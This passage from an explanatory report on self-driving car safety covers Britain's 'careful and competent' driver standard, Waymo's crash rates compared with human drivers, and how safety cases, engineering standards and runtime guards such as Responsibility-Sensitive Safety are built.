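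If neither measure worked, banning the fleet would prevent one death a year among cyclists but lead to ten more deaths overall. Fourteen car occupants would die instead of five, and they have a claim to protection too. This is a strong argument for a temporary permit with a deadline for finding a remedy, but it gives little reason to accept the risk to cyclists permanently.

It also matters that no careful human would make this mistake, although that does not make the death worse. A strange error suggests that the developers misunderstand some part of the system, and every car with the same software is likely to repeat it. Cyclists are also less able to protect themselves from such errors, because they have learned to anticipate human drivers. Still, people make errors that no machine would, such as falling asleep, and a rule against all unfamiliar errors could exclude a machine that saved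 many lives.

### Britain's careful and competent standard

The 2024 Act requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be (a positive risk balance).

The government commissioned workshops to learn what the public thought of the first, and the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes them. Researchers from the consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility met 84 people in six groups, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers from Leicester, Stirling and villages around Acle in Norfolk. Participants questioned an expert, discussed road scenarios, ranked kinds of evidence, and answered surveys before and after the sessions.

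When first asked, 37.9% of participants considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark and 44.8% were unsure. The researchers then showed them a chart that placed the careful and competent driver above the average one, and 72.6% afterwards considered the benchmark reasonable. The rise shows that explaining the benchmark can win support for it, but the sample was not representative, and the result is weak evidence of how the public would receive the phrase without an explanation.

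Participants also disagreed about how demanding the standard was. One thought half of all drivers met it, while others associated it with the best 5%. None of the Leicester non-drivers believed most drivers were careful and competent. The researchers recommend explaining it as the standard of "only the very best drivers". In criminal law, however, it is the minimum every driver must meet. If ministers describe the standard as the researchers recommend but regulators apply the legal minimum, the support recorded in the workshops will be for a stricter standard than the one in force.

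When shown crash scenarios, participants rarely accepted an excuse and tended to say that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the crash. Of the 84 participants, 35 said they would most trust independent certification or audit, and 16 chose real-world safety outcomes. Participants distrusted information that came directly from the manufacturers.

The government published ten draft principles on 17 June 2026. Vehicles should:

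- obey traffic law and the Highway Code
- stay under control
- anticipate and respond to hazards
- adapt to road and weather conditions
- behave predictably
- improve road safety for all
- interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk
- interact safely with the emergency services
- stay within their design limits
- suit the territory where they operate

The last principle also covers comparisons with human drivers, which should be with drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules. This in effect makes the attentive and sober driver part of the British standard.

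Although the Act allows a higher standard, the Department for Transport chose to require that automated vehicles be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Officials found no agreed definition of a higher standard, and a draft UN regulation on automated driving uses the same benchmark. They also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Instead, they propose to test how each vehicle behaves. They reason that if each one drives carefully and competently, the fleet as a whole will match careful and competent drivers and the roads will become safer. This inference depends on what the tests cover, since a fleet that responds badly to a cyclist swinging out around a parked car could still pass if no test included that situation.

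The draft is weaker than the government's own explanation of it on how risk is distributed among road users. The explanation states that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. Under the draft principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which could allow an increase that someone considers proportionate.

Many of the objections predate the draft. The government received 80 replies to a call for evidence in 2025, which it summarised in a second document, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Some respondents thought that a standard of matching careful and competent drivers meant accepting the current number of deaths, while others considered it a realistic balance. Of the 59 who answered a question about an equality and fairness principle, 85% wanted one. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents called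 the human standard "a floor, not a ceiling" in its *Automated vehicles* (2025), and warned that averages can hide important differences.

The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT, 2026) argued that the vehicles should measurably reduce deaths and serious injuries, and that their makers should explicitly put pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists first. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the transport technology industry, supported the draft but asked for clear definitions and objective metrics. In a separate inquiry, the London Assembly Transport Committee remained unconvinced in October that safety results from American cities would apply to London's complex streets.

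Respondents in 2025 also disagreed about near misses. RoSPA wanted companies to report all of them, but several industry respondents considered near-miss figures neither useful nor practical for judging an automated driving system. For the imagined fleet, the difference between two and three cyclist deaths a year could easily be chance. Near misses at parked cars would be far more common and could reveal the fault before anyone died.

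## What the crash records show

Waymo is the only major American robotaxi company that publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Its competitors also report crashes, but nobody can turn those counts into rates without knowing the mileage. Almost everything known about how often driverless cars crash is therefore about Waymo.

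### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

A fleet's crash rate means little without the rate for human drivers as a comparison, and the method used to calculate the human rate can greatly change the result.

If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's safety page lists both national rates for 2022, 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the second rate is the fair comparison. Using the first would make a fleet look nearly twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

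The comparison must also cover similar roads. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a fleet that stays off freeways needs a human benchmark that excludes them. Dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles it drives there. Some differences remain. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage figures are annual averages that don't show time of day.

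The hardest part of the comparison is deciding what counts as a crash. Until June 2025, federal rules made companies report any physical contact. Human drivers in California and Texas generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injury or more than $1,000 in damage, and many don't report even those. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the recorded number of human injury crashes by 0.68, the share reported, which raises it by 47%. The other approach is to remove minor incidents from the company's list.

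### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the second approach in *Rise of the machines*. They published the study in July for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers.

The researchers started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024. Many described the same event, so the reports covered 977 separate events. The researchers excluded those that happened off public roads, those with a human driving, and those that were not crashes, such as a parking-gate arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the event to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. An airbag deployment always qualified. A complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene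 usually did not. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted doubtful cases as reportable, which makes the companies' records look worse.

This left 159 crashes. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, 64 with no human driver in the car. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in the period, so its driverless crash rate was 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, also excluding freeways.

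Chance could account for only a small part of that gap. A count of 64 has a standard error of about 8 (its square root), so the underlying figure plausibly lies between 48 and 80, two standard errors either way. That is 0.96 to 1.60 crashes per million miles, or 24% to 39% of the human rate. The researchers' more exact calculation gives 25% to 40%. The human rate adds almost no uncertainty because it is based on some 900,000 crashed vehicles.

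| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is too imprecise to be of much use, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times it.

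The 35% figure for San Francisco is probably too low. Waymo drove mostly in the city itself, but the human benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. The police there also seem to record fewer minor crashes, since 53% of the crashed vehicles in their records were in injury crashes, compared with 29% in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's San Francisco rate was 0.31 per million miles, 76% lower than the human benchmark of 1.27, though that comparison is based on five crashes.

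| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle running into the back of the Waymo | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side impact at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 | 0.12–0.45 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
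| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Any non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |

Waymo's largest advantage is in crashes caused by driver inattention, such as hitting the car in front. With only three crashes, the study could not show whether Waymo's cars were safer or more dangerous for cyclists.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes people report. They excluded 308 driverless Waymo crashes as too minor. Counting 139 of them (45%) would raise Waymo's rate to the human rate. Across all companies, company reports mention police involvement in 16% of the excluded crashes. Counting the same share of Waymo's excluded crashes would put its rate at about 2.3 per million miles, still 44% below the human rate.

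### Waymo's own figures

Waymo updates its comparison every few months. As of late November 2026, the latest edition covers 271.3 million rider-only miles through June in five areas, the four above and Atlanta. "Rider-only" is the company's term for miles with no human driver in the car, with or without a passenger.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
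|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Both injury rates are more than twice as high as those in the IIHS study. Waymo counts any alleged injury to anyone in the crash, and it adjusts the human rate for unreported crashes and weights it towards dense districts. In San Francisco, these choices produce a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues used. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of that gap. Much of the rest presumably comes from comparing Waymo with drivers on the city's busiest streets instead of across the whole region.

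Without the correction, Waymo's overall advantage shrinks from 82% to 74%. A harsher test compares Waymo's broad count of injuries with the IIHS study's narrow count for human drivers. This heavily disadvantages Waymo, but its rate is still 55% lower.

The larger record also supplies the missing data on people outside cars. Waymo's vehicles had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark, 7 with pedestrians (93 expected), and 8 with motorcyclists (43 expected). On this evidence, Waymo has not made car occupants safer at the expense of cyclists, though averages can hide a specific fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

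About half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 of roughly 180, were rear-end collisions. That is 48% fewer than the 169 predicted by the benchmark, a much smaller reduction than the 96% at intersections. A careful driver can do less to prevent a crash when the driver behind fails to stop.

The method has been through academic review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, applied it to Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. They also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types they studied was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

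The advantage has also held as the fleet grew. Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes at the end of 2025, when its cars had driven about 171 million miles, roughly 100 million more than at the earlier count.

### Why deaths need so many more miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a dangerous fleet can drive a long way without one. If a fleet kills people at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *M* miles is e^(−*rM*). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is below the human one, that chance must be no more than 5% for a fleet that drives as humans do:

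*M* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3.00 / *r*

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published this calculation in 2016, using the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The required distance is about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo had driven almost exactly that far by the summer of 2026, but its cars had been in at least two fatal crashes. With one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and with two, to 578 million.

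Those distances are for a fleet that does very well. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive about 5 billion miles for even a 50% chance of demonstrating the difference.

The national rate is a rough comparison because it counts people killed and covers every kind of road. A closer comparison uses the IIHS data, in which human drivers in the four areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on streets other than freeways, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If two is the full count, the chance of two or fewer at the human rate is about 6%. This is encouraging, but it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and one more fatal crash would raise the figure to 15%. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because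 it considers the mileage too low.

Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while average drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance by Waymo's benchmark. That gap is too large to be due to chance.

In January, Zipper (2026) answered the title question of *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* with "We Don't Know." Six months later, the IIHS study made that answer hard to defend for injuries in Waymo's case, but the answer is still correct for deaths.

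Waymo's low injury rates make a low death rate likely, but they don't show how low it is. Its system avoids speeding and drunk driving, which are leading causes of fatal crashes, and crashes with serious injuries have fallen even more than those with minor ones. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation of past human crashes cannot include failures unique to software, and a rare failure of that kind could add deaths while hardly changing the number of injuries.

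### The fatal crashes

Federal reports and news accounts describe three deaths in crashes with driverless Waymos. All three cars were empty.

In January 2025, a Waymo and the car behind it were stopped in traffic in San Francisco. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Report 30270-9724*, an SUV travelling at extreme speed hit the car behind and pushed it into the Waymo. The crash also involved several other vehicles, and a person in one of them died.

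The second death was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-11713*, Waymo describes a car slowing to turn right into a parking lot and giving way to a pedestrian. A motorcyclist hit the car's rear corner and fell into the road, where a passing car struck him and drove off.

The third happened in Dallas in August 2026, a date and city that Waymo's comparison doesn't cover. An SUV hit a man who was crossing Maple Avenue away from a crosswalk. According to the police account in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, the SUV pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. EVwire reports that the Waymo was travelling at 24 miles an hour when it detected him about 150 feet ahead, and that it had begun to slow. Police reportedly found nobody at fault.

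According to these accounts, no Waymo vehicle started a fatal crash. But the accounts of the first two crashes come largely from Waymo, and the federal database does not record fault. Statistical comparisons include all such crashes regardless of fault, because the human benchmark also includes drivers hit by someone else.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics point out that Waymo drives on slow streets. Nearly half of its crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues matched the urban area and left out freeways. They could not match speed limits because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so their study only partly answers the objection. Slow streets should make crashes less severe, so the objection applies more to injuries than to the total number of crashes. Slow streets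 also tend to be busy, and the densest districts have more crashes per mile than average, so the difference in streets does not bias the comparison entirely in Waymo's favour.

A stronger objection to the injury figures is that many driverless cars are **empty cars**, with nobody inside to be injured. A human-driven car always has at least one occupant, but 31 of Waymo's 64 crashed cars had none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured the effect in a sample of the more serious crashes across all American operators. People were injured in 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars and 28% of the crashes of driverless ones. For driverless cars with passengers, the injury rate was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

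The IIHS figures allow a rough correction for empty cars. Of the 33 occupied Waymos that crashed, 15 were in crashes with a known or possible injury. If all 64 crashes had caused injuries at that rate, Waymo's advantage in such crashes would fall from about 75% to about 65%. Its advantage in total crashes would barely change, because empty cars can still crash. Waymo says its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so occupancy does not affect airbag deployments either. Those are also 82% rarer than the benchmark.

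Waymo's cars can injure other people even when they carry no passenger. If half their miles are driven empty, dividing all injury crashes by only the miles with a passenger doubles Waymo's rate to about 1.3 per million miles, roughly a third of the human benchmark. Human ride-hailing drivers also cover many miles without a passenger, but there are no public data for comparing Waymo with them.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, so they can't be used to answer the objection about them. In the areas the IIHS researchers studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on freeways and interstates. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes is a reason not to assume that its record on city streets carries over to freeways.

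The IIHS study includes impaired and distracted drivers in the human average, and acknowledges that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Nobody knows how many miles these drivers cover, so there is no exact benchmark for attentive, sober drivers. If impaired and distracted drivers cover a tenth of the miles and have half the crashes, the remaining drivers would have about 2.3 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 43% lower. Newer cars also have better safety equipment than the average car, but Waymo cites a study it did with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models over 25 million miles.

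The IIHS study is the strongest answer to the complaint that Waymo chose its own methods. Independent researchers built a different benchmark, decided for themselves which crashes to count and did not correct for unreported crashes. They still found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's figure of 82%. The study still relies partly on company data, because Waymo supplies both the mileage and the written account of each crash.

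Jang's work shows how much those accounts can matter. He used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other in each account, instructing it to go only by the position of the impact. Separate data on the damaged areas showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way. The IIHS researchers judged that Waymo was or may have been the main contributor to only 10 of its 64 crashes. Human readers may be harder to mislead than a model, but that judgement still deserves less confidence than the crash total.

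When Jang used the damage data instead, he still found that automated cars rarely run into the vehicle ahead. In rear-end crashes, they struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck, whereas human drivers strike and are struck equally often.

### Other companies

Waymo and Cruise both drove without human drivers in San Francisco during the same period. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to warrant a police report, compared with 18% of Waymo's. Cruise had 32 such driverless crashes in San Francisco before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023. It released too little mileage data for the researchers to calculate its crash rate, but human drivers in the city would take 13 million miles to have that many crashes. Waymo had covered only 2.5 million driverless miles there by the end of 2023, so Cruise probably had a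 higher crash rate than human drivers unless it drove at least five times as far as Waymo.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, had 10 police-reportable crashes in the study. None happened in driverless operation, so they provide little evidence of how its cars perform without a human driver.

Tesla's record is even harder to interpret. It had reported 15 incidents in Austin by the spring of 2026 with a fleet of fewer than 40 cars, according to Audacy's *As autonomous vehicles face growing scrutiny, Tesla, Waymo report new Austin crashes*. That would be 30 incidents per million miles if the cars had driven 500,000 miles, but 5 per million if they had driven 3 million. Waymo reported about 7.4 driverless incidents per million miles up to 2024, including minor ones, under broader reporting rules. Most of Tesla's cars also had a safety monitor aboard, so its figures reflect the car and the monitor together.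 Tesla redacts its crash descriptions, which prevents outsiders from separating serious crashes from minor ones the way the IIHS researchers did.

The Chinese operators may have driven enough for a good comparison, but no public record of their crashes and mileage is as detailed as the American one. Apollo Go's ride figures show that the service is large, but not how often its cars crash.

Waymo's results cannot substitute for these missing ones. A crash rate applies only to a particular combination of software, sensors, operating limits and staff, and companies with Level 4 systems differ in each of these. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, limits the finding to "these driverless cars" and warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

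Even Waymo's own record covers only part of its present service. The published comparison includes only five areas, none of which gets much snow.

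## How a safety case is built

Crash records describe what a fleet has already done. Before a company sends its cars into a snowy city or updates their software, it needs reasons to expect that they will still be safe. Engineers in many industries set out such reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use.

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas after fire and explosions on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to show how they controlled the hazards of their own platform, which general rules could not fully cover. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) traces the practice to inquiries into disasters like this one and sets out the method Waymo uses for its driverless cars.

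A safety case contains the reasoning for why a finished system is acceptable, so a critic can look for the weakest step. A test result is only one piece of evidence in it. If a car stops for a dummy on a test track 500 times out of 500, somebody must still explain why the dummy resembles a pedestrian and the track resembles a street. A risk assessment lists hazards and estimates how likely and severe each is, but does not argue that the finished system is acceptable. A certificate records that an outside body found some requirement met, usually without the reasoning.

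Most safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as an artefact, such as test data, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim they support.

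### A small case for a pedestrian crossing

Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk to people using marked crossings without traffic lights. The claim covers streets where the car drives at up to 13 metres per second (29 miles an hour), by day and night, in dry weather and rain.

The engineers first calculate the car's stopping distance. At 13 m/s, the car travels 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 metres during its half-second response time and 13² / (2 × 5) = 16.9 metres while braking at 5 m/s² on a wet road. The total is 23.4 metres, which they round up to 25. They then divide the top claim into four sub-claims.

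| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| From 25 metres away, the car detects at least 999 of every 1,000 people at the crossing | 6,000 recorded approaches with a pedestrian present, and no misses | The recordings resemble the streets where the car will drive |
| When it detects someone who is crossing or about to cross, it gives way | Simulations and track tests with people who hesitate, turn back or run | Simulated pedestrians move like real ones |
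| It can stop within 25 metres | Braking tests on wet asphalt | Mechanics keep the tyres and brakes in good order |
| It still stops if a sensor or computer fails on the approach | Track tests in which engineers disconnect parts | The main system and its backup do not fail together |

The company argues that the car can hit someone on the crossing only if it fails to detect the person, decides wrongly, cannot stop in time or breaks down. A reader may challenge that list as well as the evidence. The list leaves out a child who runs from behind a parked van when the car is ten metres away, so the company needs a fifth sub-claim about hidden pedestrians.

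A reviewer finds that only 40 of the 6,000 recorded approaches took place on rainy nights. With no misses in 6,000 approaches, the engineers can be 95% confident that the overall miss rate is below about 1 in 2,000. At the same confidence level, 40 approaches without a miss rule out only rates above about 7% for rainy nights. The car could fail to detect one person in fifteen on rainy nights and still have no misses in those 40 approaches.

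Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The first sub-claim does not hold for rainy nights until someone answers the defeater. The company could record about 3,000 more approaches in those conditions, or exclude rainy nights from the operational design domain (ODD). It could also make the car approach crossings at 7 metres per second when it rains after dark. The car would then stop in 8.4 metres, so it could detect people later and still stop in time, but the engineers would need evidence that it detects them at that shorter distance. They would also need to consider whether drivers behind might run into a car that slows unexpectedly.

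### What the standards cover

The engineers at the crossing would need several standards, because each covers a different part of the problem.

| Standard | Subject | An example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic parts | A camera cable fails as the car approaches |
| ISO 21448 | Designs that are inadequate even without a fault | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
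| ISO/PAS 8800 | Components that use AI | The training images include few wheelchair users |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Automated driving as a whole | Perception, braking and the backup must together keep the risk acceptable |
| UL 4600 | The completeness of the safety case | The case must also deal with dirty sensors and poor maintenance |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in situations where it could occur, and how well the people involved could control it. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. The rating for control suits a car with a driver who can brake or steer away. Favarò and colleagues noted in 2023 that engineers had not yet agreed how to count a driverless car's own ability to control a hazard.

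UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to the whole safety case. It lists topics that the case must address, including details such as charging and towing, and requires an assessment by someone independent of the people who wrote it. It does not prescribe a format for the argument or set a pass mark for the vehicle.

The two newest standards cover matters that ISO 26262 largely leaves out. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes ISO/TS 5083 as an overarching specification for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for cars that no longer rely on the driver as the final safeguard. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers hazards specific to AI, the quality and coverage of training and test data, and monitoring on the road. Chen and colleagues think developers cannot yet rely on standards alone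 for a car in which one large neural network turns camera images into steering commands, because no validated standards exist for such systems.

Researchers at the University of York have published more detailed methods. AMLAS, their method for learned components, begins with the component's job in the particular vehicle, such as detecting pedestrians from 25 metres. Engineers derive performance and robustness requirements from that job, then check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. This check should reveal the shortage of rainy nights before anyone trains the network. Training, verification and deployment follow, and each stage contributes part of the argument. The method emphasizes data so heavily because nobody can read a network's millions of weights and establish that it will detect a person in the rain.

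York's companion method, SACE, covers the whole system in an open environment. As McDermid and colleagues explain, its users identify hazards scenario by scenario, because the surroundings are too complex for a single general list. Users separately examine how the system could form a wrong picture of the world and how it could make a bad decision even if that picture were perfect.

One of SACE's eight phases covers operation outside the intended conditions, on the grounds that no autonomous system will always stay within them. If the company excludes rainy nights, it must still show what a car does when rain starts during a night ride.

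### Waymo's published method

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues divide the hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

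Waymo assesses these hazards with a range of methods, and the safety case contains a claim for each method. Two sub-claims support each claim: that the pass criterion is reasonable, and that the method provides credible evidence that the software meets it.

In collision avoidance testing, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users start and compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the conflict. To pass, the software must do at least as well as this model across groups of scenarios. The test is demanding but covers only the car's responses to other people's mistakes. Other methods have to cover the car's own mistakes, such as driving into a closed lane.

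*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software or expands its service. They include predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic law, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and how often cars stop improperly or become stranded. The specialist in charge of each method reports on the release, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides.

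The board can attach conditions to its approval. It can cap the fleet's mileage, vary the cap by city, and introduce the software gradually, so that a mistake in the safety case would affect fewer people before anyone noticed it.

No formula combines the twelve results. A single event can block a release, and Waymo says this has happened, but no criterion automatically outranks the others. This leaves room for experts to judge evidence that can't be measured on one scale, but it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check, especially because the paper gives no numerical targets. The paper calls for industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks later, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to make a safety case.

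Waymo's criterion for improper stops and strandings accounts for fleet size. Seven months after Waymo published this criterion, the San Francisco power cut overwhelmed the company's remote assistance staff. Waymo has published its method but not the safety case itself, so outsiders cannot tell whether the case omitted a citywide outage, underestimated the risk or judged it acceptable.

### Runtime guards

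In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) doubt that anyone can make a strong enough case for a large learned component on its own. Critical systems often need a failure rate below one in a billion demands. Testing cannot establish a rate that low, so engineers of conventional systems also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large neural network.

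Their remedy is to depend less on the network by adding a runtime guard, a simple component that engineers can check thoroughly and that limits what a complex component may do while the system is running. Nuclear plants have long used the same idea. Without needing a detailed model of the core, a protection system measures a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and shuts the reactor down if they leave a safe region.

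*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the idea to cars. In its design, complex software normally drives while a decision module keeps checking a safety condition, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead. If the condition fails, the module hands control to a simple controller that carries out a prescribed response, usually braking. The module returns control to the complex software once the condition holds again with a margin to spare.

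How much a guard helps depends on whether it fails at the same moments as the software it limits. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the guard misses one error in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an error gets past both once every 10 million miles. But if a tenth of the errors occur because the software has failed to detect an object, and the guard receives the same faulty data, it will miss all of those, and a dangerous error will get through about every 100,000 miles.

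### A provably safe following distance

The best-known rules for such a guard come from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
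- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Give way even when you have priority, if the other driver does not.
- Take care where you cannot see far.
- Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the rear car needs enough distance to survive a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car spends its response time still accelerating, and then brakes only as hard as the model requires. The safe distance is

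*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

where *v* is the speed of the rear car, *u* the speed of the front car, *ρ* the response time, *a* the greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the weakest braking of the rear car and *B* the hardest braking of the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

For example, two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (34 miles an hour). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 3 m/s², and braking is 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car.

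| Part of the formula | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Distance the rear car covers at its original speed while responding | 15 × 0.5 | 7.50 |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.38 |
| Braking distance of the rear car, now at 16.5 m/s | 16.5² / (2 × 4) | 34.03 |
| Less the braking distance of the front car | 15² / (2 × 8) | −14.06 |
| Safe distance | | 27.84 |

The rear car therefore needs about 28 metres, which it covers in 1.9 seconds.

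The proof first shows that in this worst case the gap is smallest either at the start or after both cars have stopped, and the formula leaves room at both moments. Whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond and then brake until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is unsafe. Each dangerous episode so ends without a collision, and the same reasoning applies to the next. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) independently verified the following-distance rule and a related rule for cars heading towards each other, using formal methods for both.

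The guarantee holds only while other drivers behave as the model assumes. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance rises to 30.7 metres. If it hits a stationary truck and stops instantly, the rear car needs 41.9 metres. The rear car's braking matters even more. On ice, where it can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 61.9 metres, assuming the front car still has good grip.

A developer could always assume the worst case, but the car would then leave gaps that other drivers would keep filling. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values that developers assume. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) concluded that it is hard to guarantee safety without making the car too cautious, because real conditions vary widely and the car's information about them is imperfect.

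*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS, 2022) points out that some assumption about how other people will behave is unavoidable. A car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop its neighbours from steering into it. RSS therefore guarantees only that the car will not cause a crash, as the model's own rules define "cause". Near a parked bus, the rules allow the car to proceed on the assumption that a hidden pedestrian will not dart into its path. If a child does, the car could hit the child without breaking any of those rules.

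The proof also assumes correct perception. If the software does not detect the car ahead, it has no distance to put into the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing separately by having independent subsystems detect the same objects. If two subsystems each make a dangerous error in about 3 of every 100,000 hours, and their errors are independent, both will err in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers could feasibly test each subsystem on around 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But heavy rain can degrade cameras and laser sensors together, in which case their errors are not independent and multiplying the two rates underestimates how often both fail.

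Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard on the road usually needs AI to perceive its surroundings. They suggest using different kinds of sensors and software, placing simpler guards around the first guard, and dividing the ODD into smaller sets of conditions.

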